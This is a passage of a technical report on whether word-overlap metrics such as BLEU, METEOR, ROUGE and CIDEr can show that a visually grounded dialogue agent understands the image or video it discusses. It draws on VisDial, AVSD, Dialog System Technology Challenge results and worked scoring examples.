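# Can text-overlap metrics tell whether a dialogue agent understands the image or video it talks about?

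## What would it mean for a dialogue agent to understand an image?

In visually grounded dialogue, a computer system answers questions about a particular image or video, and its replies should be based on what the image or video shows. One use is to help people who cannot see the picture, and who therefore cannot tell when a plausible answer is only a guess. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*, imagined a visually impaired user who hears that a friend has posted a holiday photo from Hawaii, asks whether the friend is at the beach, and learns that he is on a mountain.

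Developers have to catch it earlier, when they test the system. Many have used overlap metrics (BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr), which score a reply by the words and word sequences it shares with references, the answers people wrote to the same question. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field in *Enabling Harmonious Human-Machine Interaction with Visual-Context Augmented Dialogue System* and listed evaluation among its open problems. They judged that the metrics taken from text-only dialogue cannot measure whether an agent understands the visual information. Assessing that judgement requires knowing what the systems do, what "understand" could mean for them, and how anyone shows that a metric measures what it should.

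### The task

At each turn, the system receives an image I, a history H = (C, (Q₁, A₁), …, (Qₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)) made up of a caption C and the earlier questions and answers, and a new question Qₜ. It must produce a free-text reply Aₜ. In an example from Das and colleagues, the photo shows two people in wheelchairs. The conversation has already established that there are two of them, one male and one female, and the new question is which one is holding a racket. The right reply is "the woman". For video, a sequence of frames replaces the image, and the right reply may depend on what happened first.

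The system can use the dialogue history to work out what "she" or "it" refers to, and 98% of the dialogues that Das and colleagues collected contain at least one pronoun. The history also contains facts about the picture in words. In the usual test, the system answers the question at round t of a finished human conversation, so the earlier answers in its history are people's rather than its own.

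### Two datasets, VisDial and AVSD

Das and colleagues built VisDial, a dataset of conversations about photos of everyday scenes from COCO, a large public image collection. They paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, in a live chat. The questioner saw a one-line caption but not the photo, and asked questions to imagine the scene better. The answerer saw both and replied in ordinary conversational language. Each chat had ten questions and ten answers. Version 0.9 has one conversation for each of about 123,000 photos, or 1.23 million question-answer pairs.

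Das and colleagues hid the photo from the questioner when collecting VisDial because people in earlier datasets had looked at the picture while asking about it, and so mostly asked about things that were there. In VQA, one of those datasets, a program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87%. Das and colleagues first tried showing the questioner a heavily blurred photo, but this led to questions about pink patches, so they showed the caption instead. Only 47% of the yes/no answers in VisDial are "yes", so always answering "yes" no longer works. But a system can still learn the usual answers to common questions, since questioners who cannot see a photo tend to ask whether there are people in it and whether it is sunny.

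*Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (AVSD; Alamri, Cartillier and colleagues, 2019) extended the same kind of chat to video. Its 11,816 clips, each about 30 seconds long, come from Charades, a collection in which crowd workers filmed themselves acting out short domestic scenes written by other workers. The answerer watched the clip and read the written scene, which serves as the video's caption. The questioner saw only three still frames, from the beginning, middle and end. These showed what the room and the people looked like, which steered the questions towards events. After ten rounds, the questioner wrote a summary of the video without having watched it. In one conversation, the answerer explains that a woman puts a box on the bed, opens it and pulls out clothing. The questioner wrote that she opens the box, takes out a new shirt and puts it on.

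AVSD answers average 9.4 words, compared with 2.9 for VisDial. 57% of AVSD conversations also include a question about sound, such as whether anyone speaks, which an agent may be able to answer correctly without using the picture.

AVSD owes much of its influence to the Dialog System Technology Challenge, a competition that used the data in its seventh, eighth and tenth editions. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) describes the first of these. For the test videos, the organisers asked five more people to watch the clip, read the dialogue and answer the question, giving each question six reference answers. They also had people rate the systems' replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Entrants could train on the written descriptions as well as the dialogues, and in one of the two tasks they could not use the video.

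### Fluency, visual accuracy and visual dependence

A reply is fluent if it is well-formed, natural language. It is visually accurate if what it says is true of the image or video. It has visual dependence if it is based on the image or video, so that it would change if the relevant content changed.

Hori, Shah and colleagues (2022) print several replies from the baseline system of the tenth challenge in *Overview of Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog with Reasoning Track*. The baseline was a neural network that received both video and sound. When asked whether a video ends after a man puts a container back in the pantry, it replied, "no, he just stands there the plate, he just stands there", which is not fluent. When asked whether a man closes a cabinet when he is done with it, it replied, "No, he doesn't close the cabinet door", which is fluent but false, because he closes it straight away.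 Its reply to a question about pets in a third video, that there were no pets in the room, was both fluent and true.

The wording of that last reply doesn't show whether it came from the video. The sample dialogues in Yoshino and colleagues and in Alamri and colleagues contain the same question with the same answer, and a system could learn to deny pets from text alone. But in one of the clips from Alamri and colleagues, a cat follows a woman to the pantry. A system that based its "no pets" answer on the video would answer differently for this clip, while one repeating a habit learned from text would still say there were no pets.

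A dialogue agent's reply is a function f(I, H, Q) of the image I, the dialogue history H and the question Q. If the reply depends on the right content, its meaning changes when I is replaced with an image I′ that differs only in what Q asks about, and stays the same when I′ differs only in something irrelevant. A system that went from "two people" to "three people" when only the sofa's colour changed would be reacting to the image, but to the wrong part of it. Removing the image entirely is a cruder version of the test. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) states that if a system's outputs do not meaningfully shift when the visual input disappears, its reasoning does not rest on that input.

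Dialogue agents commonly give accurate answers that don't depend on the image or video, and this can happen in more than one way. Shah, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog and Reasoning*, warned that a language model may answer "Two people" to "How many people are in the scene?" just because that pattern is so common in the training data. Such an answer is a guess even when the video does show two people.

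They also warned that some of the written descriptions in AVSD include parts of the answers. Asked what the woman does with the box on the bed, a system that has the questioner's summary can reply that she opens it and takes out a shirt, without processing any of the video. The summary is an especially rich source of answers because the questioner wrote it after reading all ten. In the eighth challenge, the text-only system of *Bridging Text and Video* (2020) received an average human rating of 3.934, against 4.000 for the human answers. The organisers of the tenth challenge withheld the descriptions when systems answered the questions.

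People can also sometimes pick the right answer to a question about an image without seeing it. Das and colleagues asked crowd workers to rank ten candidate answers to VisDial questions, one of which was the real human answer. Workers who had the photo and the dialogue history ranked the real answer first 48% of the time. With the history alone, they did so 30% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. So some of the accuracy that seems to come from seeing the photo comes from questions that are easy to answer from context.

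How much current models rely on the image varies widely from one test to the next. Across six widely used benchmarks of single questions, Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions built more carefully to require inference from the scene. On these, the best model, GPT-6-astra, fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the image or video. The remaining correct answers were concentrated in questions with two possible answers, where the model picks one and invents visual details to support it. A reply can therefore be fluent and correct while describing an image or video the model never received.

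A reply can also depend on the visual input and still be wrong, though this gets less attention. Alamri and colleagues compared versions of their model that received different inputs and chose each answer from 100 candidates. One question asked what a man does after fiddling with something in his hands. The version given only the question chose an answer about picking up a book and flipping through it, while the version also given the video chose one about opening a door and gazing out. The man was fixing something to the wall, possibly a lightbulb. The two versions were trained separately, so this comparison is less controlled than changing the video given to a single model, but it suggests that visual input can change a reply without making it correct.

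In this report, a system understands an image to the extent that it gives accurate replies, over many questions, that depend on the right visual content. An accurate reply can be an admission of ignorance. VisDial contains many human answers like "I can't tell", which is the correct reply to some questions about some photos. Evaluators can test for understanding in this sense. The definition leaves open the philosophical question of whether a system that passed every such test would understand pictures as a person does.

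Suppose two systems give the same true reply to the same question, one based on the video and the other out of habit. Any score computed only from the reply, the references and the video must be the same for both. To tell the systems apart, we need to observe them again with something changed.

### How researchers check a metric

Researchers usually use an automatic metric in place of human raters, who are slower and cost more. To validate the metric, they score the same replies both ways and compute how well the two sets of scores agree. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which depends only on how each set of scores ranks the replies.

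The example below uses the man and his cabinet again, with the reference "yes, he closes it as soon as he is done". The four replies and all the scores are invented.

| Reply | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, he closes the cabinet door. | 5 | 0.5 |
| Yes, he shuts it. | 4 | 0.2 |
| No, he leaves it open as soon as he is done. | 2 | 0.6 |
| He stands there the plate. | 1 | 0.1 |

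Four replies make six pairs. For each pair, ask whether the metric and the raters put the same reply on top. They agree on four pairs. They disagree on two, because the false third reply borrows so much of the reference's wording that it outscores both true ones. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

τ = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

Tau is 1 when the metric and the ratings put the replies in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and near 0 when the two are unrelated. Many replies tie on a five-point scale, so researchers often use a variant called tau-b, which keeps the numerator and divides by √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)), where N is the number of pairs, T₁ the number tied in the ratings and T₂ the number tied in the metric.

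The same formula can compare whole systems if tau is computed over each system's average metric score and average human rating. Hori and colleagues report both averages for eight systems in the tenth challenge, including the baseline. Of the 28 pairs of systems, BLEU-4 (the version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to four words) ranks 25 in the same order as the raters and two in the opposite order, with one tie. That gives a tau of 23/28, or about 0.82. However, eight systems is a small sample, and a system with a better language model may get higher ratings and match the references more closely regardless of what it takes from the video.

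Reply-level agreement is tau over single replies, as in the table, and it can be poor even when system-level agreement is excellent. Suppose a metric gives true replies 0.5 on average and false ones 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. If one system gives true replies 80% of the time and another 50%, their average scores will be about 0.48 and 0.45. With 1,800 replies from each system, chance would reverse that order less than 1% of the time. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen true reply would score higher than a randomly chosen false one only about 59% of the time, for a tau of roughly 0.19 over such pairs. The metric would almost always identify the better system, but it would be close to useless for finding that system's false replies.

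## How do overlap metrics score a reply, and where does the image come in?

The organisers of the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge scored answers about videos with a program written for photo captions. The program computes BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and a version of CIDEr, as Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) explain in *Microsoft COCO Captions*. It first splits the reply and the references into words and strips the punctuation. It then looks for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. "A red cup" is a 3-gram, and it contains the 2-grams "a red" and "red cup".

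This section uses one invented example for all the metrics. A photo shows a man with a red cup, someone asks what he is doing, and the only reference answer is "the man is holding a red cup". One system replies "the man is holding a blue cup", which is false, and another replies "he has a red cup", which is true.

### BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures precision, the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in a reference. For each length n,

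pₙ = (matching n-grams in the reply, after clipping) / (all n-grams in the reply)

Clipping limits the credit for a repeated n-gram to the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) illustrates this with the candidate sentence "The The The". If no reference contains "the" more than once, at most one of the candidate's three words counts as a match.

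BLEU-N is the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths 1 to N, multiplied by a brevity penalty b:

BLEU-N = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

b = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the reply and r is the length of the reference. If there are several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the reply. Without the penalty, the one-word reply "cup" would get a perfect BLEU-1 score.

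The two replies about the cup have these precisions:

| Reply | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man is holding a blue cup (false) | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 |
| he has a red cup (true) | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 |

The false reply is as long as the reference, so it has no brevity penalty:

BLEU-4 = (6/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.64

BLEU-2 = (6/7 × 4/6)^(1/2) ≈ 0.76

The true reply shares no 4-gram with the reference, so one factor in the BLEU-4 product is zero and the score is 0. Its BLEU-2 is (3/5 × 2/4)^(1/2) ≈ 0.55 before the brevity penalty. Multiplying by the penalty, e^(1 − 7/5) ≈ 0.67, lowers it to 0.37.

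The zero comes partly from scoring one reply on its own. Evaluators normally add up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, and Chen and colleagues warn that BLEU works poorly on single sentences because long n-grams rarely match. Some programs also use smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small number. But neither method would put the true reply ahead. At every n-gram length, the false reply has more matches than the true one and no more misses, so it adds more to a system's BLEU score whatever the other replies are.

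### ROUGE-L and METEOR

ROUGE-L was designed for summaries. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the LCS has L words, recall is R = L / (length of the reference), precision is P = L / (length of the reply), and

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

The COCO program sets β to 1.2, which gives recall somewhat more weight. The false reply shares six words with the reference in order ("the man is holding a … cup") and scores 0.86, while the true reply shares three and scores 0.49.

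ROUGE-L takes word order into account, which makes it slightly sensitive to who did what. Lin's *ROUGE* uses the reference "police killed the gunman" as an example. With recall and precision weighted equally, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police", which reverses the event, still scores 0.5.

METEOR is more forgiving about wording. It pairs words in the reply with words in the reference, accepting synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of the same word as well as exact matches. If it finds m pairs, they make up a share P of the reply and a share R of the reference. METEOR then groups the pairs into as few unbroken runs as it can, and lowers the score if there are many runs:

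METEOR = (1 − γ(runs/m)^θ) × PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

With α = 0.9, γ = 0.5 and θ = 3, the false reply scores 0.84 and the true one 0.43. If the synonym dictionary lists "has" as a match for "holding", the true reply's score rises to 0.58, still well below 0.84.

### CIDEr

Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr for image descriptions. BLEU gives a match on "the" as much credit as a match on "red". CIDEr gives each n-gram a weight, known as tf-idf:

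weight = (share of the sentence's n-grams) × log(number of images / number of images whose references contain the n-gram)

An n-gram that occurs in the references for every image has a weight of zero, since log 1 = 0. For each length n, the weights of a sentence's n-grams form a vector g. CIDEr compares the vector for the reply with the vector for each reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if the sentences share no weighted n-gram:

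CIDErₙ = average over the references of g(reply) · g(reference) / (‖g(reply)‖ ‖g(reference)‖)

The final score is the average of CIDErₙ for n from 1 to 4.

This can rank the true cup reply above the false one. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. "The", "is" and "a" occur in the references for all 1,000, "he" for 400, "man" for 300, "has" for 200, "holding" for 100, "red" and "blue" for 50 each, and "cup" for 20. On single words, the true reply then scores 0.83 and the false one 0.71, because the colour now matters more than the phrase "the man is holding a".

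| Metric | "the man is holding a blue cup" (false) | "he has a red cup" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.64 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| METEOR | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| CIDEr, single words only | 0.71 | 0.83 |

But this advantage depends on how often people mentioned colours when they wrote about other photos. If "red" and "blue" each occur for 100 images instead of 50, both replies score about 0.8. If the colours are more common still, the false reply scores higher, even though the photo, the replies and the reference are the same.

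The COCO program uses a variant called CIDEr-D. Vedantam and colleagues noticed that a system could raise its CIDEr score by repeating high-confidence words in a long sentence. CIDEr-D therefore clips repeated n-grams, as BLEU does, and multiplies each comparison score by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between the reply and the reference. It also treats different forms of a word as different words.

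### SPICE and BERTScore

Two other metrics are meant to compare meanings instead of strings of words. SPICE uses a parser to break sentences into objects, attributes and relations, and measures how many of these the reply and the references share. An ideal parser would find four facts in the cup reference: there is a man, there is a cup, the cup is red, and the man is holding the cup. The false reply would match three of these, while the true reply would match only the cup and its colour, unless the program also linked "he" to the man and matched having a cup with holding it.

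BERTScore represents each word by a vector that a language model called BERT computes from the word and its context. It pairs every word with the most similar word in the other text, and calculates precision and recall from the similarities. This raises the score of a true reply that uses different words, such as "mug" for "cup". But "red" and "blue" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors, so swapping one for the other may lower the score only slightly.

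### The image is not an input

All of these scores have the form m(A, R), where A is the reply and R is the set of references. CIDEr also uses the references for the other images to count how common each n-gram is. None of the formulas includes the image I, so once people have written the references, an evaluator could delete every photo in the test set and compute the same scores.

Wang and colleagues' judgement that text-only metrics cannot measure visual understanding therefore has a basis in how these metrics work. Apart from any influence on the reply itself, the image affects the score only through what the reference writers saw, what they chose to mention and how they worded it.

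Suppose the second system adds a detail and says "he has a red cup with a chipped handle". The whole reply is true if the handle in the photo is chipped, but the last four words are a hallucination if it is intact. The reference does not mention the handle, so the reply gets the same score either way. The extra words match nothing and lower precision, so BLEU penalises a true detail as much as an invented one.

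References can also be wrong. Madhyastha and Wang (2019) note in *VIFIDEL* that crowd workers sometimes describe things that are not in the picture and leave out relevant things that are. An overlap metric scores a reply that repeats a worker's mistake higher than one that corrects it.

In support of CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues wrote that sentence similarity inherently captures accuracy, along with grammar and the choice of what to mention. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which evaluates descriptions of traffic scenes, repeats the claim almost unchanged. The claim has some merit, because a reference is evidence about the image, and a reply about the wrong subject will usually share few words with the reference.

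*CIDEr* reports an experiment in which people saw a reference sentence and two candidates, and chose the candidate more similar to the reference. When one candidate described the right photo and the other described a different photo chosen at random, the metric's choice matched theirs 99.7% of the time. When both candidates were machine-written descriptions of the same photo, agreement fell to 72.2%. The second case is much closer to what an evaluator of dialogue agents needs, since two systems answering the same question will usually be talking about the same things.

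The people in this experiment did not see the photos either. Some said they had imagined the scene to make their choice. So even perfect agreement with their choices would have shown only that CIDEr can measure how similar two sentences are, not whether either is true.

### What more references can and cannot fix

Collecting more references is the obvious remedy when a true reply scores low because of its wording. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by having one more person caption each test photo and scoring that caption as if a machine had written it. With five references per photo, the human captions had a BLEU-4 of 0.217. On a random sample of 5,000 photos with 40 references each, they reached 0.471. ROUGE-L rose from 0.484 to 0.626, and CIDEr-D from 0.854 to 0.910. People wrote the captions in both cases, so the low scores with five references mostly reflect how many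 ways there are to say the same thing.

More references also cover more of what is in the picture. Chen and colleagues modelled this by assuming that each writer mentions a visible thing with some probability p, independently of the others. The probability is high for an elephant and low for a quality such as "bright". The probability that all k writers omit it is (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.2, a single reference omits the detail 80% of the time, but six references all omit it only 26% of the time. References for dialogue should miss somewhat fewer details, because a question directs every writer to the same part of the scene.

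AVSD has six references for each test question, so its scores are not comparable with scores computed from a single reference. *HEAR* (2023), which reports results for a later video dialogue system, marks the single-reference results in its tables for this reason.

In the cup example, a second reference can raise the true reply's score just above the false reply's. If another person writes "he has a red cup in his hand", every n-gram in "he has a red cup" now matches. Only the brevity penalty still lowers the score, so BLEU-4 rises from 0 to 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the false reply.

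But another reference can only add matches to the false reply, never remove them, because BLEU gives credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of the references. Suppose the second person had instead written "he is in a blue shirt and holds a red cup". This is also true of the photo, but its description of the shirt contains "blue" and "a blue", which match the false reply's incorrect description of the cup. The false reply's precisions become 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 2/4, and its BLEU-4 rises to 0.71. The true reply still has no matching 4-gram, so its score stays at 0.

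Vedantam and colleagues saw signs of this problem with real captions. As they added references, CIDEr and ROUGE computed on single words agreed more often with people's judgements of similarity, improving up to about 50 references, while BLEU-1 agreed less often. They explained that BLEU takes the best match it can find, and that with more references, this match is more likely to come from a poor reference.

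### How "I don't know what you mean" beat every submitted system

A text-only dialogue competition produced a more striking failure. In the sentence generation track of the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge, systems had to continue Reddit conversations, each about a web page. The test set had 2,208 conversations, each with five reference replies written by Reddit users. Seven teams submitted 26 systems. Yoshino and colleagues also included a baseline that always answered "I don't know what you mean."

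The constant reply scored 2.87% on BLEU-4, or 0.0287 on the scale used above, while the submitted systems scored between 1.01% and 1.83%. Only real human replies scored higher than the constant reply. On METEOR, the constant reply beat all but one of the teams' main entries.

Yoshino and colleagues suspected that the cause was BLEU's use of precision with several references. If one of the five people replied "I don't know what you mean", the baseline gets full marks, even if the other four said something unrelated. Suppose that 2% of human replies contain a phrase like "I don't know". The baseline would match a reply in 2% of conversations with one reference, but in 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, with five independent references. A specific reply gains much less, because people rarely use the same specific words when they are free to say anything. The stock phrase also matches as a whole, which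 supplies the 4-grams that BLEU-4 needs.

Yoshino and colleagues found that almost all the systems beat the baseline when they cut the references to one, and they used single-reference BLEU for the track from then on. This result casts doubt on adding references as a way to fix overlap metrics. The video track of the same challenge used six references, but the effect is probably weaker there, because people who answer the same question about the same video agree with each other more than people commenting on a web page. They also use stock answers, though, and each added reference makes it more likely that at least one is a stock answer.

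A metric that rewards such answers is a particular problem because dialogue models already tend to give them. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) compared the scores that text-only dialogue models assigned to "I don't know" and to the real human reply. Reasonable baseline models scored "I don't know" higher most of the time.

Yoshino and colleagues found that another metric, NIST, avoided the problem even with all five references. None of the baselines came close to the best systems on it. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* introduced NIST as a modification of BLEU in which a match earns more credit if the n-gram is informative:

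Info(w₁ … wₙ) = log₂(occurrences of w₁ … wₙ₋₁ / occurrences of w₁ … wₙ)

NIST takes its counts from the references. If "I don't" occurs 400 times and "I don't know" 200 times, "know" follows "I don't" half the time, so matching the whole phrase scores one bit. If "a red" occurs 64 times and "a red cup" once, matching "a red cup" scores six bits. For each n-gram length, NIST adds up these scores and divides by the number of n-grams of that length in the system's output. It then sums the results across lengths, whereas BLEU multiplies its precisions together. The constant reply still matches the references under NIST, but those matches add little to its score.

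The raters also scored the constant reply low, giving it 2.60 out of 5 for relevance and 2.32 for interest, about the same interest score as replies picked at random from the training data. The best system received 2.99 and 2.87. NIST's weighting thus corrected a real error in BLEU, but the error concerned how informative a reply was, not whether it matched an image, because this track had no images.

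### When a common word decides whether the answer is true

CIDEr and NIST both give common words less weight. This penalizes generic replies like "I don't know what you mean" and can reward a reply that mentions the red cup. It fails when the truth of an answer depends on a common word such as "no", as it often does in visual dialogue. *Context, Attention and Audio Feature Explorations for Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (2018) used keyword lists to sort the AVSD data, and classified 61% of the questions and 43% of the answers as yes/no. About 58% of those answers were not "yes", so roughly a quarter of all answers were negative.

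Suppose the question is whether the man has a dog with him, and the reference is "there is a dog in the room with him". A system replies "there is no dog in the room with him". This reverses the answer, but the precisions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, which gives a BLEU-4 of 0.66, and ROUGE-L is 0.89. The reply "yes" is correct but scores 0 on both metrics because it shares no word with the reference.

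CIDEr hardly helps here. Suppose "no" occurs in the references for a quarter of the questions and "dog" for one question in fifty. Their weights are then proportional to log 4 ≈ 1.39 and log 50 ≈ 3.91. Cosine similarity uses the squares of these weights, so the match on "dog" counts about eight times as much as the mismatch on "no". If "a" is common enough to have no weight, the false reply has a single-word similarity of at least 0.94 to the reference, whatever the other words weigh. Longer n-grams do lower its full CIDEr score, because "no dog" doesn't match "a dog", but "yes" still scores zero.

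A second reference that begins with "yes" would give the short answer one matching word, but the length penalties would remove most of the credit. Against a single ten-word reference beginning with "yes", the reply "yes" has a perfect 1-gram precision and a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 10), so its BLEU-1 is about 0.0001. Summing lengths over a whole test set softens this penalty, because longer replies can make up for short ones. CIDEr-D penalizes each reply separately, and here it would multiply the score by about 0.32. *CIDEr-R*, which proposes a modified version of the metric, reports that CIDEr-D performs worse when there are few references and when sentences vary a lot in length. In AVSD, where answer length has a standard deviation of five words, a system that answers yes/no questions correctly but briefly can score lower than one that writes a full sentence and gets the yes or no wrong.

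## Do overlap scores agree with human raters?

Researchers first compared overlap scores with human ratings on text-only chatbots. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical help chats. Each conversation came with five possible replies: a random one from another conversation, two that retrieval programs had picked from existing replies, one written by a neural network, and one written by a person. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how well each reply suited the conversation, from 1 to 5. Agreement should be easy to find with such a wide range of replies, because a metric only has to give lower scores to the ones that are out of place.

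Liu and colleagues found little agreement between overlap scores and human ratings. They measured it with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. On Twitter data, BLEU-2 had the highest correlation of the overlap metrics, at 0.36. On Ubuntu data, no metric had a correlation they could distinguish from zero. The human ratings were consistent, with a correlation of about 0.95 between two randomly chosen halves of the raters.

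In one of their examples, a speaker suggests seeing a movie. The human reply declines and asks for something more active, while the model's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both make sense, but they share no words, so BLEU scores the model's reply 0. Some of the agreement with human raters on Twitter also came from words that carry little meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words before scoring, BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20.

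### Chatting and booking a restaurant

*Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (Sharma, El Asri and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with systems that talk about restaurants. In these systems, one component decides what to say, and the language generator turns that instruction, such as inform(food = Chinese), into a sentence, such as "I am looking for a Chinese restaurant." Eleven people rated 100 sentences from each of two datasets, DSTC2 and Restaurants.

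The table gives the Spearman correlations from both studies. Its last row compares one half of the raters with the other half.

| | Twitter | Ubuntu | DSTC2 | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Other raters | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

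Sharma and colleagues concluded that automatic metrics agree better with people in task-oriented dialogue. Their results support this for METEOR and ROUGE-L, but much less for BLEU. On DSTC2, BLEU's correlation with the ratings is negative by Spearman's measure but positive by Pearson's, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line (0.58 for BLEU-1). This is probably because raters gave most of the sentences the top mark. A few bad sentences with low BLEU scores can then produce a high Pearson correlation, even though BLEU ranks the many good ones by small differences in wording. Sharma and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to DSTC2 having only one reference for each instruction. That can't be the whole explanation, because METEOR and ROUGE-L used the same references and correlated positively with the ratings.

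The two studies differ mainly in how much good replies can vary. In the restaurant systems, the instruction specifies the content, so a good sentence will mention Chinese food in roughly the same words as the reference. On Twitter, a good reply can accept an invitation, refuse it or change the subject. Liu and colleagues had predicted that BLEU would do better on more constrained tasks, and had suggested studying the effect of additional references.

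Visual dialogue lies somewhere between the two. The system isn't told what to say, but the question and the image together leave few true answers. For example, a man in a video either closes the cabinet or doesn't, so correct answers differ mostly in their wording and in what else they mention.

### Eight systems that answered questions about videos

The tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge offers the best case for overlap metrics because it had a constrained task and six references for each question. Hori and colleagues had people rate eight systems and the original human answers. The raters considered correctness and qualities such as naturalness.

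| System | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 5 (2) | 0.372 | 0.912 | 3.569 |
| Team 4 (1) | 0.385 | 0.957 | 3.567 |
| Team 2 (1) | 0.381 | 0.888 | 3.431 |
| Team 3 (4) | 0.299 | 0.787 | 3.300 |
| Team 3 (2) | 0.286 | 0.786 | 3.262 |
| Team 1 (2) | 0.270 | 0.613 | 2.990 |
| Team 1 (1) | 0.270 | 0.607 | 2.962 |
| Baseline | 0.247 | 0.566 | 2.851 |
| Human answers | – | – | 3.958 |

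CIDEr ranks the systems in the same order as the raters, except that it swaps the top two, whose ratings differ by only 0.002. It therefore agrees with the raters on 27 of the 28 pairs of systems, for a tau of about 0.93, compared with 0.82 for BLEU-4. METEOR and ROUGE-L each get four pairs wrong, for a tau of about 0.71.

These figures are high partly because most of the pairs are easy to order. The ratings form three clusters, with three systems above 3.4, two around 3.3 and three below 3. In 21 of the 28 pairs, the two systems come from different clusters, and every overlap metric that Hori and colleagues report orders all 21 correctly. The other seven pairs have similar ratings. CIDEr orders six of them correctly, but METEOR and ROUGE-L each get only three right, which is no better than guessing. Two of the seven pairs compare versions of a single team's system.

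The choice of metric would have changed the winner. Team 2's system scored highest of the eight on BLEU-1, BLEU-2, BLEU-3, METEOR and ROUGE-L, but the raters placed it third, about 0.14 points behind the leaders.

Still, a metric that never uses the video ordered these systems almost perfectly, possibly because they answered in the same style. All the teams trained their systems on the same AVSD dialogues, so the systems learned that style from the same source. One of Team 3's systems even gave the baseline's answer word for word to a question about pets. When systems share a style, differences in their scores are more likely to come from differences in content.

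For example, one reference answer to the same challenge's question about the man and his cabinet is "yes, he closes it as soon as he is done". Team 3's correct reply, "yes, he closes the cabinet door", has a BLEU-1 of about 0.26 against that reference, while the baseline's false reply has about 0.1. The correct reply gets its score from "yes" and "closes", which are also the words that make it correct. The other five references give a correct answer more chances to match in this way.

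Human ratings and CIDEr also ranked two systems in the same order in a smaller comparison. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding is All You Need?*, had people rate their video dialogue system, DTGVD, and an earlier one, COST. Raters scored DTGVD higher on accuracy (3.678 to 3.237) and slightly higher on fluency (4.221 to 4.109). DTGVD also had the higher CIDEr score on the test questions of the seventh challenge (1.145 to 1.085).

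But the size of a CIDEr gap poorly predicts the size of the gap in quality. Here, a CIDEr lead of 0.06 came with a lead of 0.44 in rated accuracy. In the tenth challenge, Team 4's CIDEr lead of 0.069 over Team 2 came with a lead of 0.136 in overall rating. The two studies used different raters and asked them different questions, so the ratings may explain some of this discrepancy.

Overlap metrics also gave conflicting results for DTGVD. On the questions of the eighth challenge, it scored higher than COST on BLEU and CIDEr but lower on METEOR and ROUGE-L. Qin and colleagues called these deficits "unreal". They argued that their system leaves out words that are less useful but would have raised recall, and they added an average of all the metrics to balance the differences. Their explanation may be right, but it can't be tested with overlap scores, because a missing word lowers the score equally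 whether it was padding or part of the answer.

### Reply by reply on VDAct

Agreement is much lower for single replies. *A Video-grounded Dialogue Dataset and Metric for Event-driven Activities* (Imrattanatrai, Asada and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. Its dataset, VDAct, has 3,000 conversations about 1,000 videos from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. Each video shows one simulated man doing two to five activities in sequence, such as cleaning the sink and putting groceries in the fridge. The videos average 248 seconds, compared with 30 for AVSD, and more of the questions are about the order of events. As in AVSD, only the worker who answered the questions had watched the video.

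Imrattanatrai and colleagues had three annotators rate replies to about 900 questions from 90 test conversations, on a scale from 1 (incorrect) to 3 (correct). The annotators checked each reply against the reference, the video and the earlier conversation. They used the majority rating for each reply and left out replies on which all three annotators disagreed. This removes some of the hardest cases and probably raises the correlations a little.

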